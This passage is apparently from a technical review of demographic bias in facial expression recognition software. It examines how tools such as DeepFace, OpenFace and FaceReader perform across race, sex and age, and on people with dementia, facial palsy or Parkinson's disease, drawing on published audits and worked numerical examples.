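On the same pictures, the tools showed no overall difference in accuracy by sex. DeepFace was right on 80% of both men's and women's faces, and FaceReader's results were also nearly identical for the two sexes. DeepFace's results vary slightly more when combined across the four collections.

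| Emotion | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 89% | 94% |
| Surprised | 70% | 63% |
| Angry | 79% | 73% |
| Sad | 59% | 65% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but they are in opposite directions, so the equal totals are weak evidence that DeepFace is equally accurate for both sexes on each emotion.

Li and colleagues also use the result for sex to argue that the difference between races comes from training data with too few Asian faces. White faces tend to have more pronounced contours than East Asian faces, and men's faces more than women's. If pronounced contours made expressions easier to read, the programs should have done better on men, and they didn't. Li and colleagues may be right about the training data, but their argument rules out only one physical explanation, and it doesn't show whether Taiwanese and European models pose sadness in the same way.

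### Lower accuracy and shifted labels

Accuracy figures like these count the errors but ignore their direction. Suppose a program labels 100 neutral faces from each of three groups.

| Group | Labeled neutral | Labeled happy | Labeled angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 80 | 2 | 18 |

A test of accuracy would show a problem for group B but not for group C. However, group B's errors are split evenly between happy and angry, while group C's are mostly angry. If a researcher subtracts the faces labelled angry from those labelled happy as a crude measure of mood, groups A and B both score 0 and group C scores −16, although everyone had the same neutral expression.

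The two kinds of error do different harm. Low accuracy adds noise, which makes it harder to notice a real change in group B's expressions, such as patients looking less sad after treatment. A shift towards anger creates a false difference between groups A and C, which a larger sample only makes look more certain. If such a program scores job interviews, noise makes an applicant's scores erratic, while a shift towards anger causes the program to repeatedly mark the applicant as hostile.

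Research on fairness has formal versions of this distinction. Domnich and Anbarjafari (2021), in *Responsible AI*, use three of them to test for gender bias. For a program that detects a single expression, let $Y=1$ if the face shows it, $\hat{Y}=1$ if the program reports it, and let $A$ be the person's group. "Equal opportunity" requires the same recall in both groups:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=1)$$

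"Equalized odds" also requires both groups to have the same false-alarm rate, with $Y=0$ in place of $Y=1$. This is measurement invariance applied to a yes-or-no score. The third definition, "demographic parity", requires the program to report the expression equally often in both groups, whatever the faces show. That would be a bad target for research, because a program could meet it only by erasing any real difference in how often the groups smile.

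Li and colleagues measured how often the programs recognized each emotion, which corresponds to equal opportunity. They do not report which wrong labels the programs gave, so their results do not show whether DeepFace mostly mislabeled sad Taiwanese faces as "angry", "neutral" or something else.

Domnich and Anbarjafari trained six neural networks on videos of 50 people. Some networks performed differently for men and women and others did not. Those with larger gender gaps in accuracy also had larger gaps in recall and false alarms. Researchers therefore can't infer one program's gender gap from another's, even when both were trained on the same faces.

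### Smiling faces with negative labels

Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, looked for a shift in the labels by testing two research networks, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB. Neither is among the free toolkits, but OpenFace 3.0 uses the same family of network and was also trained on AffectNet, and LibreFace was trained partly on RAF-DB.

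Khan and Stinson ran both networks on FairFace, a collection of 108,000 pictures that annotators had sorted into seven racial groups by appearance. They drew up to 50 pictures for each combination of racial group and predicted emotion, for a total of 361 to 401 pictures per group. For each face that the networks had labeled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, they recorded whether the person was smiling (AU12 with parted lips) or showed no facial movement. The last column of the table gives what remains after subtracting the smiling and motionless faces.

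| Observed race | Smiling | Neutral | Any other expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 43.9% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 27.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 20.7% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 16.6% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 15.8% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 10.9% |

Negative labels were unreliable for everyone. More than half of the White faces with a negative label, and 84% of the Black ones, were smiling or neutral. The label could therefore be correct for at most 44% of these White faces and 16% of the Black ones, and probably fewer, since the last column also includes people smiling with their mouths closed.

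The share of smiling faces was significantly higher for four of the six other groups than for White faces. The difference fell just short of significance for Latino faces and was not significant for Middle Eastern faces. The share of neutral faces was significantly higher for all six groups, including Middle Eastern faces at 51.4%. Khan and Stinson again found a larger discrepancy for darker skin when they grouped the pictures by skin tone instead of race.

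They interpret all this as bias, on the assumption that an unbiased network would produce the same share of smiling faces in every group's negative labels. That holds only if the groups smile and frown equally often in FairFace. Let $s$ be the share of a group's pictures that show a smile, $a$ the chance that a smiling face gets a negative label, and $b$ the same chance for any other face. The share of smiling faces among those with a negative label is then

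$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}$$

Suppose a network gives negative labels to 5% of smiling faces and 30% of non-smiling faces, whatever the person's race. In a group where half the people smile, 14% of the negative labels go to smiling faces. In a group where 70% smile, 28% do, even though the network treats both groups the same. Most people in FairFace are smiling, and Khan and Stinson do not report how often each group smiles. Their table could also be explained by White people in FairFace looking angry or sad more often, which would make more of their negative labels correct.

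The audit also doesn't measure how often smiling people get negative labels. If few Black people in the collection looked angry, a third of the Black faces labelled angry could be smiling even if the network called only one smiling Black person in a hundred angry. To measure the error rate, researchers would need to start with smiling faces from every group and count the negative labels. I would expect that test to show a racial gap, given how consistent the results are across groups, though perhaps one of a quite different size.

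In the same paper, Khan and Stinson examined the networks' training data. They drew about 380 pictures each from AffectNet and RAF-DB, which are supposed to show expressions in the wild, and judged 46.5% of the AffectNet pictures and 35.3% of the RAF-DB pictures to be posed. Signs of posing included a smile without raised cheeks, a recognizable actor in a scene, a plain studio background, and a direct gaze under professional lighting. These signs are fallible, since people can raise their cheeks on request and sincere smiles can be faint. The samples also contained equal numbers of each emotion, whereas happy faces are far more common in the full collections, so the percentages don't apply to AffectNet and RAF-DB as a whole.

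Only 4% of the sampled training pictures showed people with the darkest skin tones, too few for Khan and Stinson to check whether the original annotators had judged these people more harshly.

### Rhue's 2018 audit and later tests of commercial programs

An earlier audit, Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), came closer to comparing people with the same expression. It tested two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, on 400 official portraits of professional basketball players. The players were all men of similar age and build, wearing similar clothes and looking into the camera. Both services rated Black players as showing more negative emotion than white players.

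In The Conversation, Rhue reports that Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as white players on average. For example, it gave almost the same smile score to Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white (48.7 and 48.1 out of 100). Both were smiling, but it scored Collison as 39.2% happy and 27% angry, and Hayward as 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry.

Face++ scored Black players as angrier at every level of smiling. Microsoft's service scored them as more contemptuous, but only when the expression was ambiguous, and the gap disappeared as the smile widened. A bias like Microsoft's would be easy to miss in a test with broad posed smiles, and would distort results most in ordinary video, where most expressions are faint.

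The comparison matches players on smile scores that came from the software. If Face++ underrates Black players' smiles, the Black players were smiling more than the white players they were matched with, and the error in their anger scores is even larger than it appears. If it overrates their smiles, part of the difference in anger scores could reflect the players' actual expressions. The audit also covers only men and the software as it was in 2018.

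Most later tests of commercial programs report accuracy, which is not enough to confirm or refute such a shift. Gudi (2026), in *Fairness in Facial Analysis*, tested FaceReader for its maker, Noldus, on about 800 laboratory pictures of young adults posing seven expressions. FaceReader was right about 80% of the time for White and Hispanic faces and 75% for Black and Asian faces. By sex, it was right about 74% of the time for men and 78% for women. If the four ethnic groups were of equal size, each had around 200 pictures, and a five-point difference between two such groups could easily be due to chance.

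Human raters had similar difficulties with the same groups, which Gudi takes as a sign that the software isn't adding a bias of its own. The accuracy figures fit at least two explanations for this similarity. The Black and Asian models may have posed less typical expressions, which any observer would find harder to recognize. Or the raters, who were probably mostly American, may have shared the biases of the people who labeled FaceReader's training pictures.

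Gudi also used about 3,100 pictures that roughly 125 people had taken of themselves at home. Emotion accuracy was similar across five ethnic groups, though about four points higher for Latin American faces. AU accuracy ranged from 64% for South Asian faces to 69% for white ones, and differed by only 0.2 points between men and women. These results are somewhat reassuring, but each ethnic group had only around 25 people.

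*AFFDEX 2.0* (2022) reports action unit (AU) results by demographic group for a much larger set of home videos. Results improved on the previous version for every group, and most for African and South Asian participants, by around 8 to 9%. The developers had about 41,000 training videos from more than 90 countries, far more than any free toolkit had for AUs.

### What is known about the free tools

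*A Critique of Automated Approaches to Code Facial Expressions* (2023), a paper for affective scientists, lists bias against certain skin colors and genders as one of three main problems with software that codes facial expressions. There is less evidence of this bias in the free toolkits than the paper suggests, and some of the evidence conflicts with the claim.

OpenFace seems to score smiles about equally well for men and women. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) found no significant difference between the sexes in its accuracy on AU6 and AU12, the cheek and lip movements in a smile. *Female, white, 27?* (Pahl, Rieger and colleagues, 2022) found that OpenFace 2.0 had its highest F1 score on African-American faces, though F1 also depends on how often each group made the movements.

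The only evidence that DeepFace's labels shift by sex comes from *Is She Smiling?*, a student project using FERPlus pictures. DeepFace recognized 85% of happy women and 78% of happy men, a difference in the same direction as in Li and colleagues' pictures. But among people without a "happy" label, it also called 25% of women and 8% of men happy. This gap in false alarms is more than twice the gap in recall, and it would not have appeared in a test using only happy faces.

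Those rates would seriously distort a comparison of men and women. If 30% of each sex were smiling, DeepFace would report happiness in

$$0.30 \times 0.85 + 0.70 \times 0.25 = 43\%$$

of the women and 29% of the men. A political scientist who used it on photographs of politicians might conclude that the women smiled half as much again as the men, when both had smiled equally often.

The project is weak evidence for the exact numbers because it reports no significance tests and DeepFace was trained on the same pictures with their original labels. Faint smiles may also have been more common among the women not labelled "happy" than among the men. Still, anyone comparing the sexes with DeepFace should check how often it wrongly labels each sex as happy before concluding that one smiles more.

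Some programs fail at the earlier step of finding the face. Domnich and Anbarjafari first tried a dlib detector, as in OpenFace 1, and could not extract the faces of people with dark skin even after adjusting the contrast. They switched to MTCNN, which OpenFace 2.0 also uses. But MTCNN found only about half of the African-American faces when Pahl and colleagues used it with another program. *SynPAIN* (2025) reports that FaceReader 9.1, a commercial program, failed to process 11.4% of computer-generated Black faces and 1.0% of White ones.

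A small study can easily miss a difference between groups. *Remote Data Collection During a Pandemic* compared OpenFace's confidence in its landmarks for children filmed in the laboratory and at home. The average was 77% for 11 African-American children and 87% for 57 White children, and the test for differences by race was not significant. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 points higher for the African-American children to 27 points lower. This result is too uncertain to support assuming that OpenFace tracks both groups equally well.

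Published tests often can't give a clear answer because they have too few pictures of some groups showing certain expressions. *A Feature-level Bias Evaluation Framework for Facial Expression Recognition Models* (2025) reports fewer than 20 pictures of African-American faces showing fear in all of RAF-DB, with the training and test sets combined. With 20 test pictures, a single error changes the accuracy by five percentage points.

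Researchers can get larger samples by letting software assign race, but this adds errors. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) cites an accuracy of 68% for DeepFace's race labels on FairFace. If software assigned a fifth of the people in each of two equally large groups to the other group, a real 10-point gap in expression accuracy would appear as a 6-point gap. The errors may not be random, because a dark or blurry picture makes both race and expression harder to judge.

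Hu and colleagues describe OpenFace 3.0, the newest version, as trained on "diverse populations" and mention possible bias in their ethics statement, but they report no results by race, sex or age. Nobody appears to have published a test of Py-Feat's scores by skin tone either.

Better data already exist in the 7,805 home videos that Bishay used. About 37% of the participants were white, 24% East Asian, 14% South Asian, 13% Latin and 9% African, and 55% were women. Nine percent is about 700 videos, whereas Pahl and colleagues tested OpenFace on 20 African-American people. But Bishay reports only overall results for each program, so the largest test of the free tools on a mixed population does not show whether they work equally well for each group.

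## How well do they read older people, children and people with illnesses that affect the face?

Most of the people in AU datasets are young adults. Pahl and colleagues examined nine datasets, including DISFA and BP4D, and had four coders estimate people's ages where the datasets didn't give them. The average age across the 526 people was 27, and 71% of the frames showed someone between 20 and 30.

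### Action units at different ages

Pahl and colleagues then tested OpenFace 2.0 on three datasets that its developers had not used for training. They also tested NISL2020, a neural network that came second in an AU-detection competition. The F1 scores below are averages over five AUs for OpenFace (1, 2, 4, 6 and 12) and three for NISL2020 (4, 6 and 12). The videos also differ, so the scores are comparable only within a column.

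| Age | People, OpenFace test | F1, OpenFace | People, NISL2020 test | F1, NISL2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–14 | 18 | 0.39 | 13 | 0.72 |
| 15–24 | 96 | 0.37 | 166 | 0.62 |
| 25–34 | 34 | 0.38 | 219 | 0.60 |
| 35–44 | 4 | 0.31 | 23 | 0.57 |
| 45–54 | 2 | 0.30 | 9 | 0.30 |
| 55–64 | 1 | 0.14 | 9 | 0.22 |
| 65–74 | 1 | 0.06 | 5 | 0.36 |
| 75–84 | – | – | 1 | 0.22 |

Both programs do much worse on older people, and Pahl and colleagues conclude that age is the strongest bias they found. A decline with age is believable, but OpenFace's figures are weak evidence of its size. Only eight of the 156 people were over 34, and each of the last two scores comes from one person. All eight apparently come from AffWild2, a collection of videos filmed in uncontrolled conditions, because the other two datasets contain children and people in their twenties. Someone of any age who hardly smiles or frowns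 will also get a low F1. The two people aged 45 to 54 have the best AU1 score of any age group (0.77).

The NISL2020 results are stronger evidence because they include 24 people over 44. But many of these people probably come from a set of shoulder-pain recordings with poor video quality, on which NISL2020 scored only 0.27 overall. This makes it hard to separate the effect of age from the effect of poor video.

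OpenFace's scores varied less with the other characteristics. Its F1 was 0.40 for men and 0.35 for women, with the largest difference on AU1 (0.55 and 0.37). F1 was 0.45 for the 20 African-American people and 0.37 for the 121 Euro-Americans. It was 0.30 for Asian people and 0.28 for Hispanic people, but there were only seven people in each of these groups. Beards made no clear difference, but F1 was lower with glasses (0.31) than without them (0.39). The largest drop was on AU6, from 0.49 to 0.31. Frames can hide the wrinkles that AU6 produces. Since more people wear glasses as they get older, glasses could explain part of a difference in accuracy between age groups.

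Pahl and colleagues found no sign that AU scores were less biased than emotion labels, even though coding a movement takes less interpretation than naming a feeling. They compared the two using NISL2020 on CK+, a set of posed expressions. AU detection was more accurate overall, but the gaps between groups were about as large. The network detected AUs slightly better in men (0.61, against 0.56 in women) and emotions slightly better in women (0.44, against 0.40 in men). Scores for the best and worst of four ethnic groups differed by 0.09 on both tasks, though two of those groups had only five people each. The comparison did not cover age.

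### Wrinkles and loose skin

Aging produces many of the same edges and shapes that OpenFace uses to detect movement. The fold beside the mouth, for example, deepens with age as well as in a smile. Permanent lines between the brows look like AU4, and lines beside the eyes look like AU6. Sagging cheeks can turn the mouth corners down as AU15 does, and loose skin on the upper eyelid narrows the eye.

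For video, OpenFace subtracts a person's typical face by default. This should remove a wrinkle that is always there, but it may create a different error. The invented figures below give the strength of the fold beside the mouth for two people who smile equally broadly.

| | Younger, at rest | Younger, smiling | Older, at rest | Older, smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
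| Fold minus resting value | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

A detector that reports a smile whenever the fold's value exceeds 0.6 classifies the younger person correctly but also reports a smile on the older person's resting face. If it first subtracts the resting value and uses a threshold of 0.5, it no longer makes that error, but it misses the older person's real smile because their fold was already deep at rest and could deepen less. Without the subtraction, as in OpenFace 3.0 or with a single photograph, a false smile is the more likely error.

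Facial movements may also change with age. *Bridging the gap in FER* (Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work that links the difficulty of reading older faces to a gradual decline in facial muscle function. It also cites a study that found older adults use the muscles of the lower face more than younger people do. So a low score for an older person could accurately reflect a weak movement.

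### Emotion labels on older faces

Li and colleagues found DeepFace less accurate on older faces but did not report which wrong labels it gave them. Gaya-Morey and colleagues looked at this by training three networks of their own on about 257,000 AffectNet pictures and testing them on posed laboratory photographs of children, adults aged 18 to 59 and adults aged 60 and over.

In all three networks, the largest difference between age groups was for neutral faces. The networks often labeled older people's neutral faces as sad or angry, and they also confused sadness with disgust more often in older people. They often labeled children's sad and angry faces as neutral. A program with these errors would show people becoming sadder and angrier with age even if everyone in the study had the same expression.

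Gaya-Morey and colleagues mapped the pixels that most affected each of the networks' answers. For sadness, anger and neutral, the networks relied on similar areas, mainly the forehead, the eyes and the corners of the mouth. Age leaves lines in these places, so wrinkles are a plausible cause of the confusion, though the maps can't prove it. However, the networks recognized fear better in older people than in children.

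The simplest of the three remedies they tried changes only how much each training picture counts. If $N_{s,a}$ is the number of pictures with expression $s$ in age group $a$, and $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest such group, each picture gets the weight

$$w_{s,a} = \frac{N_{\min}}{N_{s,a}}$$

Weighting each picture by $N_{\min}$, the size of the smallest group, divided by the size of its own group gives every combination of expression and age the same total weight, $N_{\min}$. If the smallest group had 50 pictures and there were 10,000 pictures of happy adults, each of those 10,000 would have a weight of 0.005, for a total of 50. However, a few mislabeled pictures in a small group can badly distort the results.

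With the best network, the weighting raised the average F1 for older people from 0.75 to 0.81 and narrowed the gap between them and younger adults from 0.09 to 0.04. Scores rose slightly for younger adults and fell by about 0.01 for children. With the smallest network, nearly half of the narrowing came from lower scores for younger adults. One of the two other remedies trained the network to estimate the person's age as well as the expression, and the other supplied the age directly. Both generally raised scores for older people too, but the second requires the researcher to know each person's age.

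All the older faces came from one collection, FACES, so some of the original gap may be due to that collection. It has 114 pictures of older people for each expression except surprise, for which it has none. Encouragingly, the remedy worked even though the ages in AffectNet were software estimates with a typical error of about five years. But it doesn't help people who use the existing free tools. Hu and colleagues, for example, don't mention weighting by age when training OpenFace 3.0.

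Commercial programs also seem to do worse on older faces. Gaya-Morey and colleagues describe a test in which four of them did best on the youngest adults in FACES and worst on the oldest, especially for angry and neutral faces.

### Children and babies

Results for school-age children are mixed. OpenFace and NISL2020 both had their highest F1 at ages 5 to 14. Pahl and colleagues attribute this to ERIK, a set of very clear recordings of 13 children, although ERIK made up less than a fifth of the frames in OpenFace's youngest group. For emotion labels, the best unweighted network that Gaya-Morey and colleagues tested averaged 0.78 for children and 0.84 for adults. They also cite a study in which FaceReader agreed well with human raters on computer-generated faces of most age groups, but not on those of children.

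Babies have larger eyes and a smaller jaw relative to the rest of the face than adults do, and few wrinkles or furrows. *Infant AFAR* compares OpenFace with human coding of 43 four-month-olds playing with their mothers and 80 thirteen-month-olds reacting to soap bubbles or to losing a toy. About half of the older group had a condition that makes the face slightly asymmetric.

For AU4, the lowering of the brow, OpenFace agreed with the coders slightly less than chance would predict. The published figures also reveal the kind of error. The measure of agreement, $S$, is twice the accuracy minus one, so the value of −0.08 for the four-month-olds means that OpenFace was right on 46% of frames. The F1 was 0.25, and the coders found AU4 in 10% of frames. Only one combination fits these numbers:

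| | Share of all frames |
|---|---|
| AU4 present, OpenFace reports it | 9% |
| AU4 present, OpenFace misses it | 1% |
| AU4 absent, OpenFace reports it | 53% |
| AU4 absent, OpenFace reports nothing | 37% |

OpenFace caught nearly all the frowns but reported a frown in about 60% of frames. The same calculation for the thirteen-month-olds gives 57%, when the true figure was 11%. Smooth skin alone should lead to missed frowns, so the false alarms may come from the proportions of a baby's face, which OpenFace measures using facial landmarks. Brow lowering is part of a crying face, so a study that relied on this score would record distress in contented babies.

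OpenFace did better on smiles (AU12), with an F1 of 0.63 in the younger babies and 0.69 in the older ones. *Infant AFAR* introduces a detector trained first on adults and then on babies. Its F1 for smiles was 0.77 in the younger group and 0.78 in the older, and its F1 for brow lowering (AU4) was 0.73 and 0.56.

Noldus trained Baby FaceReader 9, its commercial program for babies, on still pictures of infants aged 6 to 24 months. *Automated facial expression measurement in a longitudinal sample of 4- and 8-month-olds* warns that the program may work less well on younger infants, who have more fat under the skin and less pronounced features.

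### Dementia

Because illness often accompanies old age, a study of older patients needs healthy people of similar age for comparison. In *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations*, Taati, Zhao and colleagues (2019) compared 44 cognitively healthy older adults with 42 who had dementia and lived in long-term care, and found that software placed facial landmarks less accurately on the group with dementia. They also tested two facial action units (AUs), though Pahl and colleagues note that the sample for this was small.

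In *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019) extended the work to seven landmark methods. They used eight frontal pictures of each of the same 86 people, most taken while a physiotherapist moved the person's body to find out what hurt. A method succeeded on a picture if its average error was at most 5% of the face's diagonal. All seven succeeded significantly less often on people with dementia than on those without it. The table shows the four methods that Asgarian and colleagues also retrained on pictures of these older adults, always testing on people left out of the training.

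| Method | Healthy, original | Dementia, original | Healthy, retrained | Dementia, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLNF | 72% | 63% | 88% | 76% |
| AAM | 88% | 72% | 94% | 84% |
| FAN | 82% | 62% | 96% | 90% |
| CFSS | 80% | 66% | 57% | 37% |

CLNF, from Baltrušaitis and colleagues, is the most relevant to OpenFace users because it places landmarks in much the same way as OpenFace. Retraining made CLNF more accurate for both groups but widened the gap between them from 8 points to 12.

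Retraining FAN, a neural network, lowered its failure rate from 38% to 10% on people with dementia and from 18% to 4% on people without it. The gap between the groups fell from 20 percentage points to 6, so Asgarian and colleagues' conclusion that retraining cannot reduce it is too strong. Their pessimism is easier to understand from the ratio between the failure rates. FAN failed about twice as often on people with dementia before retraining, and about two and a half times as often afterwards.

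Averaged over the seven methods, the gap was larger at the eyes, nose and mouth than at the brows and jaw. This matters for software that detects pain from the face, which would be especially useful for people who can no longer describe their pain. According to Prkachin and Hammal (2021, *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*), the movements that reliably accompany pain are a lowered brow, tightening around the eyes, a wrinkled nose or raised upper lip, and an open mouth. People with and without cognitive impairment make the same movements. All but the lowered brow involve the eyes, nose or mouth, where the gap was larger, so the software could miss pain in people who cannot report it themselves.

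### Facial palsy, stroke, ALS and Parkinson's disease

Facial palsy usually weakens or paralyzes one side of the face, so a smile may lift only one corner of the mouth. If few of the faces used to build OpenFace's shape model had one mouth corner much higher than the other, the model will tend to place the corners too close to level, making the smile look weaker. Büchner and colleagues (2024) reject a similar type of three-dimensional face model for palsy patients because its templates come mostly from healthy faces.

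*Toward an Automatic System for Computer-Aided Assessment in Facial Palsy* (Guarin, Yunusova and colleagues, 2019) measured the error of a popular landmark method available in the dlib and OpenCV libraries. Three clinicians marked 68 landmarks on photographs of 200 patients and 10 healthy people making eight expressions. On the 10 patients kept for testing, the average error was 8.6% of the distance between the eyes, compared with 7.1% for healthy people. In OpenFace's aligned image, 8.6% would be about 4 pixels, half the width of a HOG cell.

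The true gap may be larger because the clinicians started from positions suggested by software and moved them only where necessary. Any error they overlooked became part of the ground truth.

When Guarin and colleagues retrained the method on 1,440 photographs of other patients, the error for patients fell to 6.0%, slightly below the 6.9% for healthy people. The original method had learned from 11,500 photographs, so the type of face mattered more than the number of pictures. *Automatic Facial Landmark Localization in Clinical Populations*, by Guarin and Taati, reports that 320 photographs of 40 people were enough to remove a neural network's bias. The contrast with the dementia results may come from the pictures, since the palsy patients faced the camera in good, constant light, while many of the people with dementia were filmed or photographed during a physical examination.

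Expression recognition tools can do little better than guessing on people with facial palsy. *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy* describes a study by Xu and colleagues in which 45 patients posed six emotions. Their network identified the correct emotion 24% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Training on palsy patients raised its accuracy to 67%.

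Stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles, can also weaken the face. *A New Dataset for Facial Motion Analysis in Individuals with Neurological Disorders* (Bandini, Rezaei and colleagues, 2021) found that existing facial landmark models made larger errors on both groups of patients than on healthy people of the same age. The dataset, Toronto NeuroFace, includes only 14 stroke patients, 11 people with ALS and 11 healthy people. *A systemic review of facial expression recognition (FER) in stroke* calls it the only public collection of its kind, and researchers have used it to build programs that diagnose stroke.

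There is less evidence on how well these tools read people with Parkinson's disease. *Estimation of Orofacial Kinematics in Parkinson's Disease* (2020) compares how well ordinary and depth cameras distinguish patients from healthy people, using facial landmark models not adapted to patients. It leaves retraining the models for future work.

### Errors that look like symptoms

Parkinson's disease gradually makes the face less mobile and more "mask-like". Patients' spontaneous smiles often lack the raised cheeks that make a smile look sincere, according to research cited in *Objectifying Facial Expressivity Assessment of Parkinson's Patients*. A program that misses movements on patients' faces would also report reduced facial movement.

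Suppose a group of patients and a group of healthy people each raise their cheeks in 20% of video frames, and the program detects 80% of these movements in the healthy group and 55% in the patients, with no false alarms.

| | True share of frames | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 20% | 16% |
| Patients | 20% | 11% |

The patients with Parkinson's disease appear to raise their cheeks almost a third less often. This matches what neurologists know about the disease, so people are unlikely to suspect an error in the software. Reduced facial expression is a real symptom, and *The Story behind the Mask*, a review of the subject, notes that researchers using electrodes found differences in patients' facial muscle activity as early as 1982. But finding the expected difference doesn't show that the software can measure it.

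A program's scores can correlate with clinicians' ratings of severity even if the scores contain little information about expression, because the program may fail more often as a disease gets worse. In the palsy study, even the retrained network's accuracy fell from 72% for mild paralysis to 62% for severe paralysis. Treatment trials have a related problem. A drug that makes movements larger also makes them easier to detect, so the program would count more smiles even if patients were smiling more broadly but no more often.

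Errors can also make patients appear to have symptoms they don't have. If a study of depression compared patients in their seventies with volunteers in their thirties, it could find more sadness in the patients only because the software labels neutral older faces as sad.

Such errors can make programs that diagnose illness from the face more accurate without anyone noticing. *Detecting Dementia from Face-Related Features with Automated Computational Methods* reports 79% accuracy with HOG features and 71% with AUs. HOG features also record wrinkles and glasses, and they only partly remove the effects of lighting, although the paper argues that such features remove them. If the landmark detector makes more mistakes on people with dementia, those mistakes could help the classifier distinguish them from healthy people. The classifier might still be useful for screening if the disease itself causes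 the mistakes. But its accuracy wouldn't show that patients move their faces differently, and it could fall if the landmark detector became better at reading patients' faces.

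## Where do the group differences come from, and can they be reduced?

Retraining on patients closed the gap in landmark errors between people with facial palsy and healthy people, so training data are an obvious possible cause of the differences by race and sex too. The people who labeled the training pictures may also have judged men and women by different standards, and skin color or face shape may itself make a movement easier or harder for software to detect.

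### Who is in the training pictures

AffectNet, the source of OpenFace 3.0's emotion labels, doesn't record anyone's sex or race. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Heritage*, estimated both with FairFace, a network trained on the image dataset of the same name. The percentages in the table are calculated from their counts.

| Label | Pictures | Women | White |
|---|---|---|---|
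| Happy | 134,038 | 60% | 71% |
| Neutral | 74,566 | 45% | 64% |
| Sad | 25,331 | 44% | 64% |
| Angry | 24,765 | 28% | 69% |
| Surprise | 14,027 | 46% | 70% |
| Fear | 6,339 | 49% | 73% |
| Disgust | 3,787 | 46% | 68% |
| All | 282,853 | 51% | 68% |

About 7% of the faces in the training set are Black, 6% East Asian, 2% Indian and 1% Southeast Asian. Only 61 pictures in the set show an Indian face labeled "disgust".

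Dominguez-Catena and colleagues call a shortage of one group across the whole dataset "representational bias", and a different mix of groups under each label "stereotypical bias". AffectNet has a representational bias by race. It is almost perfectly balanced by sex overall, but men make up 72% of the faces labelled angry, which is a stereotypical bias.

In AffectNet, 8.8% of Black faces and the same share of White faces are labelled "angry", compared with 4% of East Asian and 11% of Middle Eastern faces. These proportions can't explain why a network trained on AffectNet would call Black people angry more often than White people with the same expression.

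Hosseini and colleagues used DeepFace to assign race, gender and age to the faces in AffectNet, RAF-DB, FER-2013 and ExpW, a fourth collection from the internet. White people made up more than half of each collection. The researchers' overall bias score is highest for AffectNet (30.4%) and lowest for FER-2013 (27.9%), but this ranking means little. One of the score's seven components measures how much knowing a person's gender helps predict the emotion label. The paper reports values of 0.26 to 0.33 for this component, but its own formula and pooled counts give about 0.02.

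A stereotypical bias can distort a network's answers even if every training label is correct. For a picture that could be angry or neutral, the best guess depends on how well the picture fits each label and on how common each label is:

$$\frac{P(\text{angry} \mid \text{picture})}{P(\text{neutral} \mid \text{picture})} = \frac{P(\text{picture} \mid \text{angry})}{P(\text{picture} \mid \text{neutral})} \times \frac{P(\text{angry})}{P(\text{neutral})}$$

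In AffectNet, the ratio of angry to neutral faces is 0.44 for men and 0.21 for women. If a faint frown is three times as common in angry faces as in neutral ones, the odds that a face with that frown is angry rather than neutral are 1.3 for a man and 0.6 for a woman. A network that has learned these proportions and can distinguish men from women will therefore label the same frown as angry on a man and neutral on a woman.

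### Changing the mix on purpose

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues created imbalances in a dataset to test which kind does more harm. They cut AffectNet down until every label had equal numbers from each group, then skewed it in three ways. In the first, they changed a group's share by the same amount under every label. In the second, they changed it only under "happy", and in the third, they raised it under "angry" while lowering it under "sad". They trained 198 networks on the resulting datasets and tested them on AffectNet's 3,488 test pictures.

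Skewing particular labels made the networks treat the groups more unequally than skewing the whole collection did, and skewing "angry" and "sad" in opposite directions usually had the largest effect. The error rate also rose, by up to 5% when no women were left under one of the labels. Fairness and accuracy therefore declined together in these networks, contrary to the common view that developers must trade one for the other.

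The real collection is less extreme. Women make up 28% of its angry faces, which is closer to an even split than to none. The test pictures also carry AffectNet's labels, so if the annotators judged men and women differently, a network that reproduced their judgments would be scored as correct.

Representation seems to matter more for AUs, where the training sets contain few people. In *Uncovering the Bias in Facial Expressions*, Deuschel, Finzel and Rieger trained the same network on 37 women, on 37 men, or on 37 people of both sexes, and tested each version on ten women and ten men. All the recordings came from laboratories, and most of the expressions were acted.

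| Trained on | F1, women | F1, men |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Men | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Training only on men lowered F1 for women by about 0.1, but men's F1 was no lower after training only on women than after training only on men. Deuschel and colleagues suspect that the women's faces varied more, for example in hairstyle. They mapped the pixels that the network trained only on men used to detect AU1 (raising of the inner brows), and found that one woman's bangs counted as evidence against the movement. Each test group had only ten people, so one or two unusual faces could account for much of the pattern.

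A network trained on 104 people with light skin had an F1 of 0.63 for light skin and 0.55 for the 19 people with dark skin. Nineteen people were too few to train a second network on dark skin, so the experiment can't show whether the lower score came from the lack of dark skin in the training data or from movements being harder to detect on those faces.

Networks trained on the same data can still differ in how biased they are. Hosseini and colleagues trained seven networks on the four emotion collections combined. Two convolutional networks, ResNet and XceptionNet, had the smallest group differences, while ViT and CLIP, which use the newer transformer design, had the largest. The design may be responsible, but CLIP was also trained for only five rounds, compared with 30 for the other three.

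### Do raters see more happiness in women?

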